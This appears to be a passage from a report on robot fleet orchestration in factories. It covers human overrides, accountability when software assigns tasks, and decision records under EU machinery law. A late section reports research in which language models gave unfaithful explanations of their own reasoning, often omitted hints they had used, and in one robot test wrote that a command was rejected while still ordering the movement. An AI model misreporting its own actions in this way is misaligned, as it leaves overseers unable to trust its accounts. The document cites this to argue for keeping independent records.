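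Her argument also affects the fan-out estimate. Suppose a new orchestrator clears the 60 simple exceptions among the example plant's 80 per shift by itself. Those used to take the engineer 2 minutes each, and the remaining 20 take 10 minutes each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions per shift for the engineer | 80 | 20 |
| Average time per exception | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total time per shift | 320 minutes | 200 minutes |
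| Average wait, simple model | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Fan-out | 31 | 49 |

The orchestrator has removed three quarters of the exceptions but only three eighths of the engineer's work, and a stuck robot waits almost as long as before. The engineer also gets less practice, with 20 exceptions per shift instead of 80. A supplier who assumed that each exception still took 4 minutes would calculate a fan-out of (480 + 4) / 4 = 121. If a plant then gave one engineer 60 robots, the engineer would face 60 difficult exceptions, or 600 minutes of work, in a 480-minute shift. A plant should therefore measure handling times again after every large software improvement, before it adds robots or removes people.

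### Whether overrides improve results

An engineer with enough time may still make the plan worse by overriding it. An override replaces a decision that the orchestrator has made or proposed, so it helps only if the engineer's choice is better. The best field evidence on overrides comes from retail, warehousing, medicine and purchasing. Moving racks between production lines is a different task, so these results are a better guide to whether overrides help or hurt than to how much.

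In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that the tool has little data on a new product, while a merchant may have heard about it from customers. For a mature product, the data probably already contain most of what the merchant knows.

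A later experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops had the opposite result. According to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, letting merchants adjust the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the software. The algorithm still calculated stock levels from the adjusted forecasts.

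The two experiments suggest that people should correct inputs and leave outputs alone, but they can't establish this, because they may also have differed in their merchants, products and software. The approach does suit factories, where entering a closed aisle once lets the orchestrator replan every robot. Similarly, if a technician says that a rework bench will be free in 90 minutes instead of 20, correcting the estimate takes one entry, while redirecting the next four racks by hand takes four.

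The same experiment showed that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily bring more profit. A plant that evaluates its engineers' corrections should therefore look at late racks and spoiled boards, as well as whether the corrected repair time was more accurate.

### Better information, or an easier job

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, distinguished two reasons why packers depart from an algorithm's instructions in the warehouses of the Chinese retail group Alibaba. The algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to fill it. Packers deviated for 5.8% of packages, and on average this made packing slower. In an information deviation, the packer knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution. A complexity deviation occurs when the packer is unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly, for example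 because the items would fit the small box only in one awkward arrangement.

They then changed the algorithm to predict which packages a worker was likely to move to a larger box and to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large trial, Alibaba assigned orders at random to the old version or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

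This trial tested a better algorithm and didn't compare packers who could override with packers who couldn't. It still shows plants that repeated overrides can reveal a fault in the plan. If engineers on every shift reroute robot 9 to avoid the corner by the loading dock, the orchestrator's estimate for that corner is probably wrong, and correcting the map would make those overrides unnecessary. If technicians keep refusing racks at the end of a shift because unloading them takes 15 minutes, the plan should stop sending them racks at 21:50.

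Reordering a queue is closer to what the engineer on shift does. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) studied 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists, doctors who interpret medical images. The system assigned cases to doctors' queues at random, which helped separate the effect of reordering from the difficulty of the cases. Doctors tended to pick out similar cases and cases they expected to finish quickly. They reordered more often as they gained experience, although reordering made them slower on average.

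Robustness checks in Ibanez and colleagues' online appendix suggest that taking a case out of order lengthened the reading by about 5% to 11% for an inexperienced doctor, and by less for an experienced one. Picking the case that looked shortest added about another 4%. Pearson, in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, a trade press report based on a blog post about the study, puts the overall increase at 13% and the time lost at 2,494 hours a year.

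Doctors read similar cases faster when the cases happened to follow one another in the queue. But when doctors searched the queue to group similar cases themselves, they read more slowly overall, because choosing cases took more time than the repetition saved.

An engineer who rearranges 14 racks by hand loses time in the same way. If each change takes 2 minutes, ten changes take 20 minutes, which is enough time to handle five exceptions. Software can group similar racks in almost no time, so if grouping saves set-up time, it is better to add it to the orchestrator's objective. The comparison is limited because the radiologists were ordering their own work, while an engineer's reordering can help a production line even if it slows the engineer down.

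### Production planners

In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, Fransoo and Wiers compared production planners' decisions with their planning system's recommendations. They chose a setting where the system represented reality adequately, so a poor model couldn't explain the differences. The planners still neglected most recommendations, and more so when the planning problem was complex. That may be a poor time for people to take over, since an optimiser has the greatest advantage on problems with many interacting parts. But Fransoo and Wiers measured how often planners disagreed with the system, which doesn't show who was right.

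Other studies cover factory purchasing. *Human-machine interaction in order decisions* examined about 180,000 orders at a manufacturer of materials handling equipment and linked planners' deviations to features such as variable demand, delivery time and uncertain supply. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, used four years of orders from a large manufacturer in the same business to predict when a planner would improve a recommendation. Orders unlikely to be improved went through automatically, and the planner reviewed the rest.

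This automated about 84% of the recommendations and kept three times as many of the planners' improvements as random automation would. Automating 84% at random would keep about 16% of the improvements, so the targeted method probably kept about half. Planners had far less to review, but the company lost the other half of their improvements. Whether the reduced workload justifies that loss depends on how much each improvement is worth.

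Figures from an earlier version of the work make it possible to calculate this. According to Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, planners adjusted 5.9% of the orders that still reached them, and 47% of those adjustments were improvements. Suppose the example plant's engineer did equally well. Out of 100 proposals, the engineer would improve about 2.8 and change about 3.1 without improving them. If each improvement saved 20 minutes of lateness and each of the other changes cost 10, the result would be

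2.8 × 20 − 3.1 × 10 = 25 minutes

That leaves 15 seconds per proposal, which is less than a review takes. The earlier formula for the value of an approval counted only the mistakes an engineer catches, but a full calculation must also subtract the good decisions the engineer spoils.

Automation also removes evidence about when people are useful, because nobody learns whether a planner would have improved an order that the software placed without review. Imdahl and colleagues therefore included the value of learning when they set the threshold for automation. Their predictions stayed accurate over time despite the missing reviews and large changes in the data. A plant can apply the same idea by continuing to send the engineer some decisions that seem routine.

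### When a person adds information

Whether overriding helps may depend as much on the person as on the situation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Courts are very different from factories, and judges rarely see the consequences of their decisions as soon as engineers do. But the result is a reason not to give all engineers the same freedom to override without checking how their overrides turn out.

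The reason for an override matters too. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, found that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding a model when there was little past data or great uncertainty. They could make results worse when other people put pressure on them or when their incentives pointed the wrong way. In the example plant, these findings would suggest the following expectations, which nobody has tested on a robot fleet:

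| Override by the engineer | Reason | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sends racks around the main aisle | A delivery that the software doesn't know about | Adds information |
| Allows extra time for a new product's first racks | The software has no past journeys with this fragile load | Adds information |
| Does all the short transports first | The queue looks long | Adds noise |
| Moves line 3's rack to the front | Line 3 has phoned four times | Adds noise, unless the calls contain a new fact |
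| Changes an assignment that looks odd | The nearest robot didn't get the job | Usually adds noise |

The last case is the hardest for an engineer. An odd choice may be an error, or the optimiser may be keeping the nearest robot free for another job. Before overriding it, the engineer should be able to name a fact that is missing from the orchestrator's data or recorded wrongly there. The engineer can often enter that fact into the system as a correction. An engineer who can't name one may still be right, but is relying on a hunch.

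This test shouldn't apply to stopping a robot or holding a suspect part, where the engineer should act first and explain later.

Frequent overrides can also hide conflicts that people need to settle. *The Fifth Column* describes a planning process that relied on politics and manual overrides, and whose plans seemed feasible only because no one person saw all the constraints together. The optimisation software that replaced it showed planners the smallest set of conflicting promises, how much they would gain by relaxing limits they had treated as absolute, and several nearly optimal plans instead of one. In the example plant, such software could show that line 2's Friday order and line 3's service target can't both be met within the inspection station's 480 minutes. The production planner could then settle the conflict, and engineers on three shifts would no longer have to override each other.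 The software could also show how much lateness a quality limit causes, but that figure is not permission to break the limit.

### Testing overrides in the plant

Comparing overridden jobs with the rest doesn't show whether overrides help, because engineers tend to step in when a job is already in trouble. Overridden jobs would therefore finish late more often even if every override helped.

Rerunning the shift in simulation, with and without the override, is a safer way to judge whether the override helped, provided the simulation includes the fact the engineer acted on. For example, if the engineer sent a robot around a pallet in the aisle and the simulation leaves out the pallet, the detour will wrongly appear to have wasted time.

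For low-risk decisions, the plant could run an experiment. When the engineer proposes changing the order of two transports, the software would make the change half the time, at random, and record the lateness of all the jobs affected. If lateness has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the plant would need about 140 proposed overrides in each half to reliably detect an average difference of 5 minutes. At ten proposals per shift, that would take 28 shifts.

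Engineers would have to agree to this beforehand, and it must exclude stops, quality holds and anything else that protects people or parts. They should also record a reason in a few words, such as "aisle blocked" or "customer phoned". After 28 shifts the plant could see which reasons tend to go with improvements, but it would need more data to be sure about any one of them.

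## Accountability: who must answer for a task no person assigned

A trial of overrides can show whether engineers improve the plan on average, but a customer with faulty boards wants to know who let those particular boards through. Suppose line 2 of the example plant has a rush order that must leave by truck at 17:00. A rack of 40 boards goes from the line to the shipping dock without inspection, and a week later five of the boards fail in the customer's machines. The orchestrator, not a person, assigned the transport, and robot 9 drove the rack to the dock.

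Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens and applies it to software that learns from data. In that definition, an actor owes an explanation to a "forum", which can question the actor, judge the answer and possibly impose sanctions. Anyone setting up such an arrangement must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For the escaped batch, the forum could be the customer, who wants to know which other boards are suspect, or the plant's quality engineer, who wants to know how a rack could get past inspection.

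Several neighbouring ideas give different answers in the same case:

| Idea | Question | Answer for the escaped batch |
|---|---|---|
| Causing an outcome | What made it happen? | A fault in the boards, the missing inspection, the transport order and robot 9 |
| Holding a role | Whose job was it? | The engineer on shift directed the fleet; the quality engineer was in charge of release |
| Moral blame | Who acted wrongly? | Perhaps nobody, or perhaps someone who knew that racks could skip inspection and kept quiet |
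| Legal liability | Who must pay under the law or a contract? | Possibly a company whose staff all took reasonable care |
| Accountability | Who must explain, and face the consequences? | Whoever held the decisions that let the rack through |

Robot 9 helped cause the harm but can't answer for it. Cooper and colleagues cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A person can be accountable without being to blame. For example, a quality engineer who started last month may have to explain a release procedure that a predecessor wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with liability. An insurer can settle the liability by paying for the boards, but the customer will still want to know whether the next rack will skip inspection too.

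### What the duty needs

A named person must hold the duty. If "production" must answer for uninspected racks, the engineers on three shifts can each assume that another will do it.

The accountable person also needs authority that matches the duty. An engineer who must answer for uninspected racks but needs the shift supervisor's permission to hold one back can only report what the supervisor decided. Before a decision, the engineer needs to see whether the rack has passed inspection, and afterwards they need enough information to reconstruct what happened.

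Finally, someone must be entitled to ask for an explanation and able to impose consequences based on it. A weekly report on the orchestrator's decisions doesn't make anyone accountable if nobody reads it. The consequences needn't be punishments, and can include paying for a recall, repairing a rule, or losing the right to change weights until after more training. People will probably report fewer errors if the plant dismisses them for every one they admit.

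### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines will do harm for which society cannot justly hold anyone responsible. One of his examples is a lift control system that closely resembles a fleet orchestrator. It decides which lift in an office tower goes to which floor and learns from the traffic how to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The maker can reply that nobody could have predicted the failure, because the software had changed its own parameters since installation.

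The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control, which means that they knew the particular facts and could choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control a particular action.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for that action.

Matthias added that society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so the gap will last if he is right.

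Requiring people to know the particular facts before holding them responsible is stricter than ordinary judgement. A manager who stores solvent beside an oven doesn't know on which day it will catch fire, but is still responsible for the fire. Foreseeing the kind of outcome is enough knowledge for responsibility, and control over the rules can then be enough control. Suppose an orchestrator makes one bad assignment in 1,000. Nobody can say which of a shift's 600 assignments will be bad, but the chance of at least one in five shifts is about 95%. Matthias anticipated this reply and answered, correctly, that a statistic about lifts is no guarantee against errors. But a known error rate still gives the people who run the system a reason to take precautions, and they control whether they take them.

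The case is harder when nobody has thought of the kind of error. A learned policy might start sending racks through the rework cell because an old routing table lets them go from there straight to the dock. A check at the dock that accepts only racks with a recorded pass would block this route even though nobody foresaw it. People can prevent an outcome without predicting how an orchestrator might reach it, but only if they have thought to forbid that outcome. They might not think to forbid heavy racks from passing a measuring machine so often that the vibration spoils its readings.

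The claim that nobody can predict or control the machine fully applies only to orchestrators whose policy keeps learning on the factory floor. Engineers can recalculate an optimiser's choices, and they can test a frozen learned policy before use and replay its decisions afterwards. Matthias thought continuous learning unavoidable where conditions keep changing, for instance when a week-long conference on the 34th floor alters lift traffic. A plant could insist on fixed, tested versions instead, though the policy would adapt more slowly. If management prefers continuous learning, it can answer for that choice.

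A person can also accept in advance a duty to answer for things they will not control, as a production manager with 60 employees does every day. Accepting this duty doesn't create blame, because agreeing to explain an accident isn't the same as carelessly causing one. The acceptance also has to be genuine, and a sentence in a job description achieves little if the job gives its holder no power over weights, staffing or updates.

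A company can answer for a task even when no single employee had control, because it can investigate, pay and change its procedures. But its payment may not affect anyone who made the decision. Cooper and colleagues note that a forum may hold people such as corporate officers accountable for harm they didn't directly cause, because of their position or their ability to explain it. If the company names an officer, the customer has someone to question.

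These objections leave part of the gap open. Matthias used "responsible" both for someone who should be able to explain their intentions and for someone who deserves reactions such as resentment or praise. His argument weakens the idea of deserved blame more than the duty to explain. He described a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm through nobody's fault, so society shares the loss. A bad assignment in a factory can also be nobody's fault, but the factory can still require someone to find out what happened.

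### Version one: the engineer set reasonable weights

In the simplest version of the escaped batch, the engineer had given line 2's racks a weight of 5, within the range the production planner allows. Two years earlier, the integrator who installed the orchestrator had entered inspection as a penalty of 500 points instead of a hard constraint. On the day of the rush order, three late racks were waiting, enough for skipping an inspection to carry a lower penalty than doing it, as in the earlier example of soft constraints.

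Nissenbaum called this kind of difficulty the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, the person whose action came last before the harm is often not the one who made the important decision. Cooper and colleagues describe four levels at which she found the problem, and a robot fleet has all of them:

- Within a company, no single person makes all the development decisions.
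- Separate groups of engineers write different parts of the software, and some parts come from other firms.
- Programs depend on other programs, as the orchestrator depends on the MES and the fleet manager.
- Hardware contributes too, so a missed label could be the fault of the scanner, the code or the connection between them.

In this case the planner accepted the rush order, the engineer chose the weight, the integrator chose the penalty, and the plant's acceptance test never covered three late racks waiting at once. A different choice at any of these points could have sent the rack to inspection.

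Each of the four can owe a full account of their own decision, rather than a quarter of a shared explanation. The engineer has a good answer, because the weight was reasonable and someone else set the penalty. The integrator has to explain why it turned a rule about inspection into a penalty for skipping it. Management has to explain why it accepted a system in which enough lateness could outweigh a quality check.

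"Many hands" describes a difficulty but can then serve as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues themselves call tracing such harms through pre-built models "an addressable technical challenge". Here an engineer could rerun the afternoon's schedule with inspection as a hard constraint and find the cause within a few hours. The responsibility gap doesn't apply either, since anyone who knew the weight and the penalty could have worked out what three late rush racks would do. But the rerun might show that four different changes would each have saved the batch, and nothing in the schedule would show which of the four people ought to have acted, because that depends on duties the plant assigned beforehand.

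### Version two: one approval out of 200

Now suppose the orchestrator proposed the route and the engineer approved it. The request was one of 200 in an eight-hour shift. At the example plant, exceptions from the robots take 320 minutes of that shift, which leaves 160 minutes for requests, or 48 seconds each. If it takes three minutes to look up a rack's inspection record, checking all 200 would take ten hours.

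In a footnote on software for diagnosing lung cancer, Matthias considered the remedy of having an expert check every result. He wrote that if an expert could do this, nobody would need the machine. A factory can spare a person to check some decisions, but not 200 of them.

After the boards fail, the log shows the engineer's name next to the word "approved". The engineer may then become a "moral crumple zone", a term Elish (2019) coined in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had little control, protecting the reputation of the technology.

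Her main industrial case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were feeding cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

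The autopilot case Elish describes is even closer to the approval screen. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only be the pilot's error. A supplier could use the same reasoning to claim that its orchestrator worked properly because the engineer had a "refuse" button.

However, not everyone who gets the blame is in a crumple zone. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25 radiation machine, where investigators traced massive overdoses to a software error and patients sued the manufacturer. She examines perceptions of blame in a few well-known accidents, mainly in the American press, so her work doesn't establish how often operators are blamed unfairly. The label also applies only if the operator had little control, which somebody has to establish in each case. Elish accepts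 that the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had enough information to react, although their training and the aircraft's design had prepared them badly.

The engineer's accountability depends largely on what the screen showed. If it showed "Line 2 to dock, due 17:00", the approval had nothing to do with inspection. If it showed "NOT INSPECTED" in red and the engineer clicked anyway, a heavy workload is only part of the explanation, even though people tend to follow software that is usually right. It also matters whether the engineer could have let requests wait. If every unanswered request stopped the line, taking more time would have delayed production. Management decided how many requests one person would receive, so it is accountable for leaving the engineer 48 seconds per decision. The engineer is accountable for reporting the overload, if there was someone to report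 it to.

### Version three: the supplier changed the model overnight

In the last version, the plant had tested only the old model. The supplier installed a new one at two in the morning, and that afternoon the new model sent the rack to the dock.

Matthias's account of ordinary machines gives a fairly clear answer here, although the case may look like the responsibility gap. The operator is responsible as long as the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. The operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator because it lets the operator know in advance how the machine will respond. After an unannounced change, the manual describes a model that the plant no longer has, so responsibility for the model's behaviour returns to the supplier, at least until the plant knows of the change and has had time to test it. The new behaviour also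 came from a release by someone at the supplier, not from learning on the factory floor.

The supplier might reply that every model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this defence with a hypothetical program that detects skin cancer and is right 94% of the time. Its developers can call any single mistake expected, even when carelessness caused it. Nissenbaum described an older form of the excuse, in which programmers treated "bugs" as a natural hazard.

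Suppose the contract requires 99.5% of assignments to be valid. The old model made one invalid assignment in 10,000, and the new one makes one in 500. At 600 assignments per shift, invalid assignments rise from about one every 17 shifts to an average of 1.2 per shift. The supplier should have to explain that increase even though both models meet the requirement.

Management's share of the accountability depends on how updates were arranged. If it switched on automatic updates to save the cost of testing, it has to answer for running an untested model. If the supplier offered no way to decline or delay an update, management has to answer only for signing such a contract. The engineer on shift controlled neither the update settings nor the contract, but becomes accountable once the first uninspected rack is discovered, because they can then hold the other racks.

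### Control without approving every task

All three versions raise the question of how much control people need before they can fairly be held accountable. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, in a debate that began with autonomous weapons. Under "tracking", the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", every outcome must be traceable to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

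Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An orchestrator that assigns 600 transports without anyone's approval could meet both if it can't ship an uninspected rack and the quality engineer understands that rule and answers for it. The orchestrator with 200 approvals does worse, even though it involves a person far more often. Boards need inspection because a faulty one may harm a customer, and neither the software nor the hurried engineer was responding to that reason.

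Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in this approach. "Reasons" can mean the considerations that actually move people or the ones that should. If the plant's managers cared only about the 17:00 truck, an orchestrator that skipped inspection to meet it would be tracking their actual reasons. Quality limits need the second meaning, so somebody has to decide which reasons should count, and designers can't learn that just by asking the managers what they want.

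The tracing condition is also easy to meet formally. The engineer's name beside "approved" connects the outcome to a human, and a crumple zone works the same way. A plant therefore has to check whether the person at the end of the trace had the time, information and authority to affect the outcome.

### What floor workers can ask for

Technicians and dock workers receive tasks from the same orchestrator, but they usually have less influence over it than the engineer does. In many workplaces, software that assigns work also records how fast people do it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) studied this in Amazon's warehouses through two years of research in workers' online communities and interviews with 16 workers from 16 US sites.

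Amazon had not told all its workers how it tracked their work. One wondered in his first week how managers could tell him how many packages he had handled. Workers had to explain gaps of more than about three to five minutes between scans. Managers then decided whether to clear the recorded gap, and some workers said a good relationship with the manager helped. One said more than two hours of such gaps meant instant dismissal. Another said that when a conveyor stopped, the missed time counted against her.

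The interviewees came from online forums, where people with grievances may be overrepresented, and none was a manager. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they do show an arrangement in which workers must account to the system's owner for every few minutes of their time and have to seek out explanations of the system themselves. A factory could easily end up with the same arrangement. Suppose robot 9 loses its position, a technician in the rework cell waits 12 minutes for a rack, and the orchestrator logs 12 minutes of inactivity. The technician shouldn't have to prove that the robot was late, because the fleet manager already has the data.

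Companies often keep such systems opaque so that workers can't manipulate them. In the warehouses this hardly worked, since workers learned the rules from each other online. One stower with ten identical books scanned one book and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten away in a pile, which made him look faster. Another worker printed the barcodes of items and their locations and scanned them while standing still. Most of these tricks kept productivity figures high, so managers had little reason to object. In an electronics plant, the same habit could be dangerous, because a technician under time pressure who scans one board's label for a whole rack records inspections that never took place.

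This kind of pressure existed before the software. Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory that paid bonuses for output above a quota. He found that workers, himself included, made a game of beating the quota by improvising tools and speeding up machines. Speeding up a soldering oven would break a quality limit, and a plant that rewards speed shares responsibility when people do this.

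Workers can reasonably expect to know before their first shift what the system records, how it calculates any score and who sees it. They don't need a written reason for each of 600 transports, but when a task or score affects their pay, health or job, a person who can correct a mistake should give them the reason. That person's own results shouldn't improve if the mistake stays. For instance, a technician who receives eight heavy racks in a row should be able to find out whether this was chance or a rule that favours the fastest bench.

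They also need the right to hold a rack without being penalized. In the escaped batch, the dock worker may have been the last person who could have noticed the missing inspection label. If holding the rack would have lowered that worker's score, the plant can hardly blame them for loading it.

### Dividing the duties

The following division gives each party only what it can control. The quality engineer keeps the decision to release parts throughout.

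| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for | What it should not answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on shift | Weights within a set range, holds, individual approvals | Settings they chose, what they did once they knew of a problem, reporting an overload | Hidden penalties, untested models, approvals they had no time to examine |
| Plant management | Staffing, number of approvals, choice of system, acceptance of updates | Workload, acceptance tests, treatment of workers, the reply to the customer | Faults in a model that no reasonable test would have found |
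| Integrator | How the software and robots connect, how written rules become limits | Whether "inspect before shipping" became a hard constraint, whether the right data reach the right program | Weights the plant changed after the handover |
| Supplier | The model, its training, its updates and its instructions | Notice of changes, error rates for each version, known limits | Use that its instructions clearly ruled out |

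Some faults arise where the supplier's software connects to the integrator's. For example, the supplier might rename a status from "tested" to "complete", and the integrator's connection might treat "complete" as a pass. The supplier documented the change, and the integrator built the connection correctly for the old version, so each can blame the other. The customer shouldn't have to work out who is responsible. Plant management should answer for the whole system, and its contracts should require the integrator and the supplier to explain their parts to it.

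Management could object that this makes it take the blame for failures it had little power to prevent. It usually has more power than the engineer did, because it chose the system and can delay an update, add staff or use another supplier for the next contract. A small plant that buys from a large supplier on fixed terms has much less power, but it can still add its own check at the dock without the supplier's cooperation.

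Before the orchestrator goes live, a plant can test the division of duties by working through the escaped batch on paper. Each party writes down what it would tell the customer the next morning and which data it would need. If the integrator and the supplier each refer a question to the other, nobody yet holds the duty to answer it.

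## Records and legal duties after a defect or an injury

Each party needs data recorded at the moment of the decision to explain its part in the escaped batch. A decision record is the stored data that lets someone reconstruct one task assignment afterwards. EU law also requires machines to keep certain logs, but for another purpose, and a plant that kept only those logs could not explain why robot 9 took an uninspected rack to the dock.

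### What a decision record holds

A sufficient record of that transport might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the escaped rack | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Job 4471, rack 17, requested at 16:38:20, assigned at 16:38:22 | Which decision is this? |
| Options considered | Inspection first or straight to the dock; robots 4, 9 and 12; a score for each | What else was possible? |
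| Weights and constraints in force | Line 2 at weight 5, set that morning by the engineer; skipped inspection at 500 points, set two years earlier by the integrator | Which settings shaped the choice, and whose were they? |
| Software and model versions | Orchestrator, model, solver and map | Which software made the choice? |
| Sensor state | Robot positions, batteries, last label scan, inspection queue | What did the software take to be true? |
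| Approvals | Name, text on the screen, times of opening and answering, requests waiting | Could the person examine it? |
| Overrides | Original assignment, replacement, name, reason | Did a person change it? |
| Outcome | At the dock at 16:44, on the truck at 16:52, five boards failed a week later | What happened? |

What else the record needs depends on the orchestrator. An optimiser that stops after two seconds may find a different plan on a faster computer, so its record needs the time limit and the plan it found, as well as the inputs. If a learned policy sometimes chooses at random, its record needs the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. A language-model agent may answer the same request differently the next day, and its supplier may later withdraw the model, so its record needs the full text the model received and every command it issued.

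The MES, the orchestrator, the fleet manager and the robot each keep their own logs, so the logs need a shared job number and clock. If the inspection station's clock runs three minutes slow, a rack that left on the truck at 16:52 and was marked as passed at 16:53 will appear to have passed at 16:50, before it left.

Assignment records need little storage. At 600 assignments per shift and three shifts a day, records of 50 kilobytes each come to about 33 gigabytes a year. Raw sensor data need much more. If each robot produced one megabyte per second, 20 robots would fill 1.7 terabytes a day, so a plant would probably keep raw scans only for the minutes around a stop or a collision.

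People with a stake in what the record shows may be able to edit it. One protection is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint, which exposes the edit if someone outside the plant, such as the customer, has a recent fingerprint to compare.

### Which fields settle the escaped batch

A log that contains only "robot 9, rack 17, line 2 to dock, 16:38" fits all three versions of the case. Other fields tell them apart:

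| Version | Decisive fields | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer set reasonable weights | Options with their scores; settings and who entered them | Skipping inspection cost 500 points and saved 600, and the integrator chose the 500 |
| The engineer approved the route | Text on the screen, times, requests waiting | Whether "NOT INSPECTED" appeared, and whether the engineer had three minutes or 48 seconds |
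| The supplier changed the model overnight | Model version, time of installation, all inputs | From the same inputs, the old model sends the rack to inspection and the new one sends it to the dock |

The comparison in the last row is possible only if someone has kept the old model. If a plant rents its orchestrator as an online service, its contract should therefore require the supplier to keep withdrawn versions, or at least to rerun a disputed decision on them.

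Even a complete record contains only what the software received and considered. If a wrong label made rack 17 look inspected, investigators can correct the record only by examining the boards, checking a camera image or asking the tester what they remember.

### Why a later explanation cannot replace the record

A language-model agent has no reliable access to the calculation behind its earlier commands. If someone at the plant asks why it sent the rack to the dock, the agent will write new text based on the question and whatever data it can still read.

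In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible, but it did not describe how the model had done the sum.

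Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, but it can also leave out the deciding factor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In the robot experiment at Fraunhofer IPA, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected a command but still ordered the movement.

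These tests used exam questions, arithmetic and one humanoid robot, and the models tested are no longer the newest. Newer models may explain themselves more faithfully, but a plant could confirm that only by comparing their explanations with records. Explanations can still help engineers decide what to check. If the agent says it treated "complete" as a pass, an engineer can check within minutes whether the recorded input contained that word.

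Under a related duty in section 1.1.6 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, machinery with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including what it will do and why. This duty concerns future actions, so a robot that announces "turning left to avoid a pallet" could satisfy it without storing anything.

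### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store time-stamped sensor data and relevant internal states, including the robot's decisions and, ideally, the reasons for them. They argued that without this data, investigators may be unable to find out why a robot caused an accident, and then nobody can establish who is accountable.

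Aviation investigations also depend on more than a recorder. Crash investigators have legal access to the data and the expertise to interpret them, and they can interview people about what no instrument measured. If only the robot's maker can read a factory recorder, the investigation is left to a company that may be liable.

When a fleet robot injures someone, its recorder holds only part of the evidence investigators need. Suppose robot 9 strikes a technician near the rework cell. Its recorder could show what the scanner detected, when braking began and how fast the robot was moving. Investigators would also need the decision record, with a clock that matches the robot's, to learn why the orchestrator had sent six robots through that aisle in ten minutes and that an engineer had reopened the aisle at 14:05.

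### The logs that EU machinery law requires

From January 2027, three provisions in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation will require machines to record data:

| Provision | What the machine must record | Which machinery | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1.1.9 | Evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration | Machinery in general | No period stated |
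| Section 1.2.1, first list, point (f) | Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine's sale or first use | Machinery in general | Five years after the upload |
| Section 1.2.1, second list, point (b) | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Machinery with self-evolving behaviour or logic, designed for varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

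Section 1.1.9 also covers hardware that gives access to critical software, and it requires the machine to identify at all times the software it needs to operate safely. If someone changes the size of robot 9's protective zone, the robot must keep evidence of the change.

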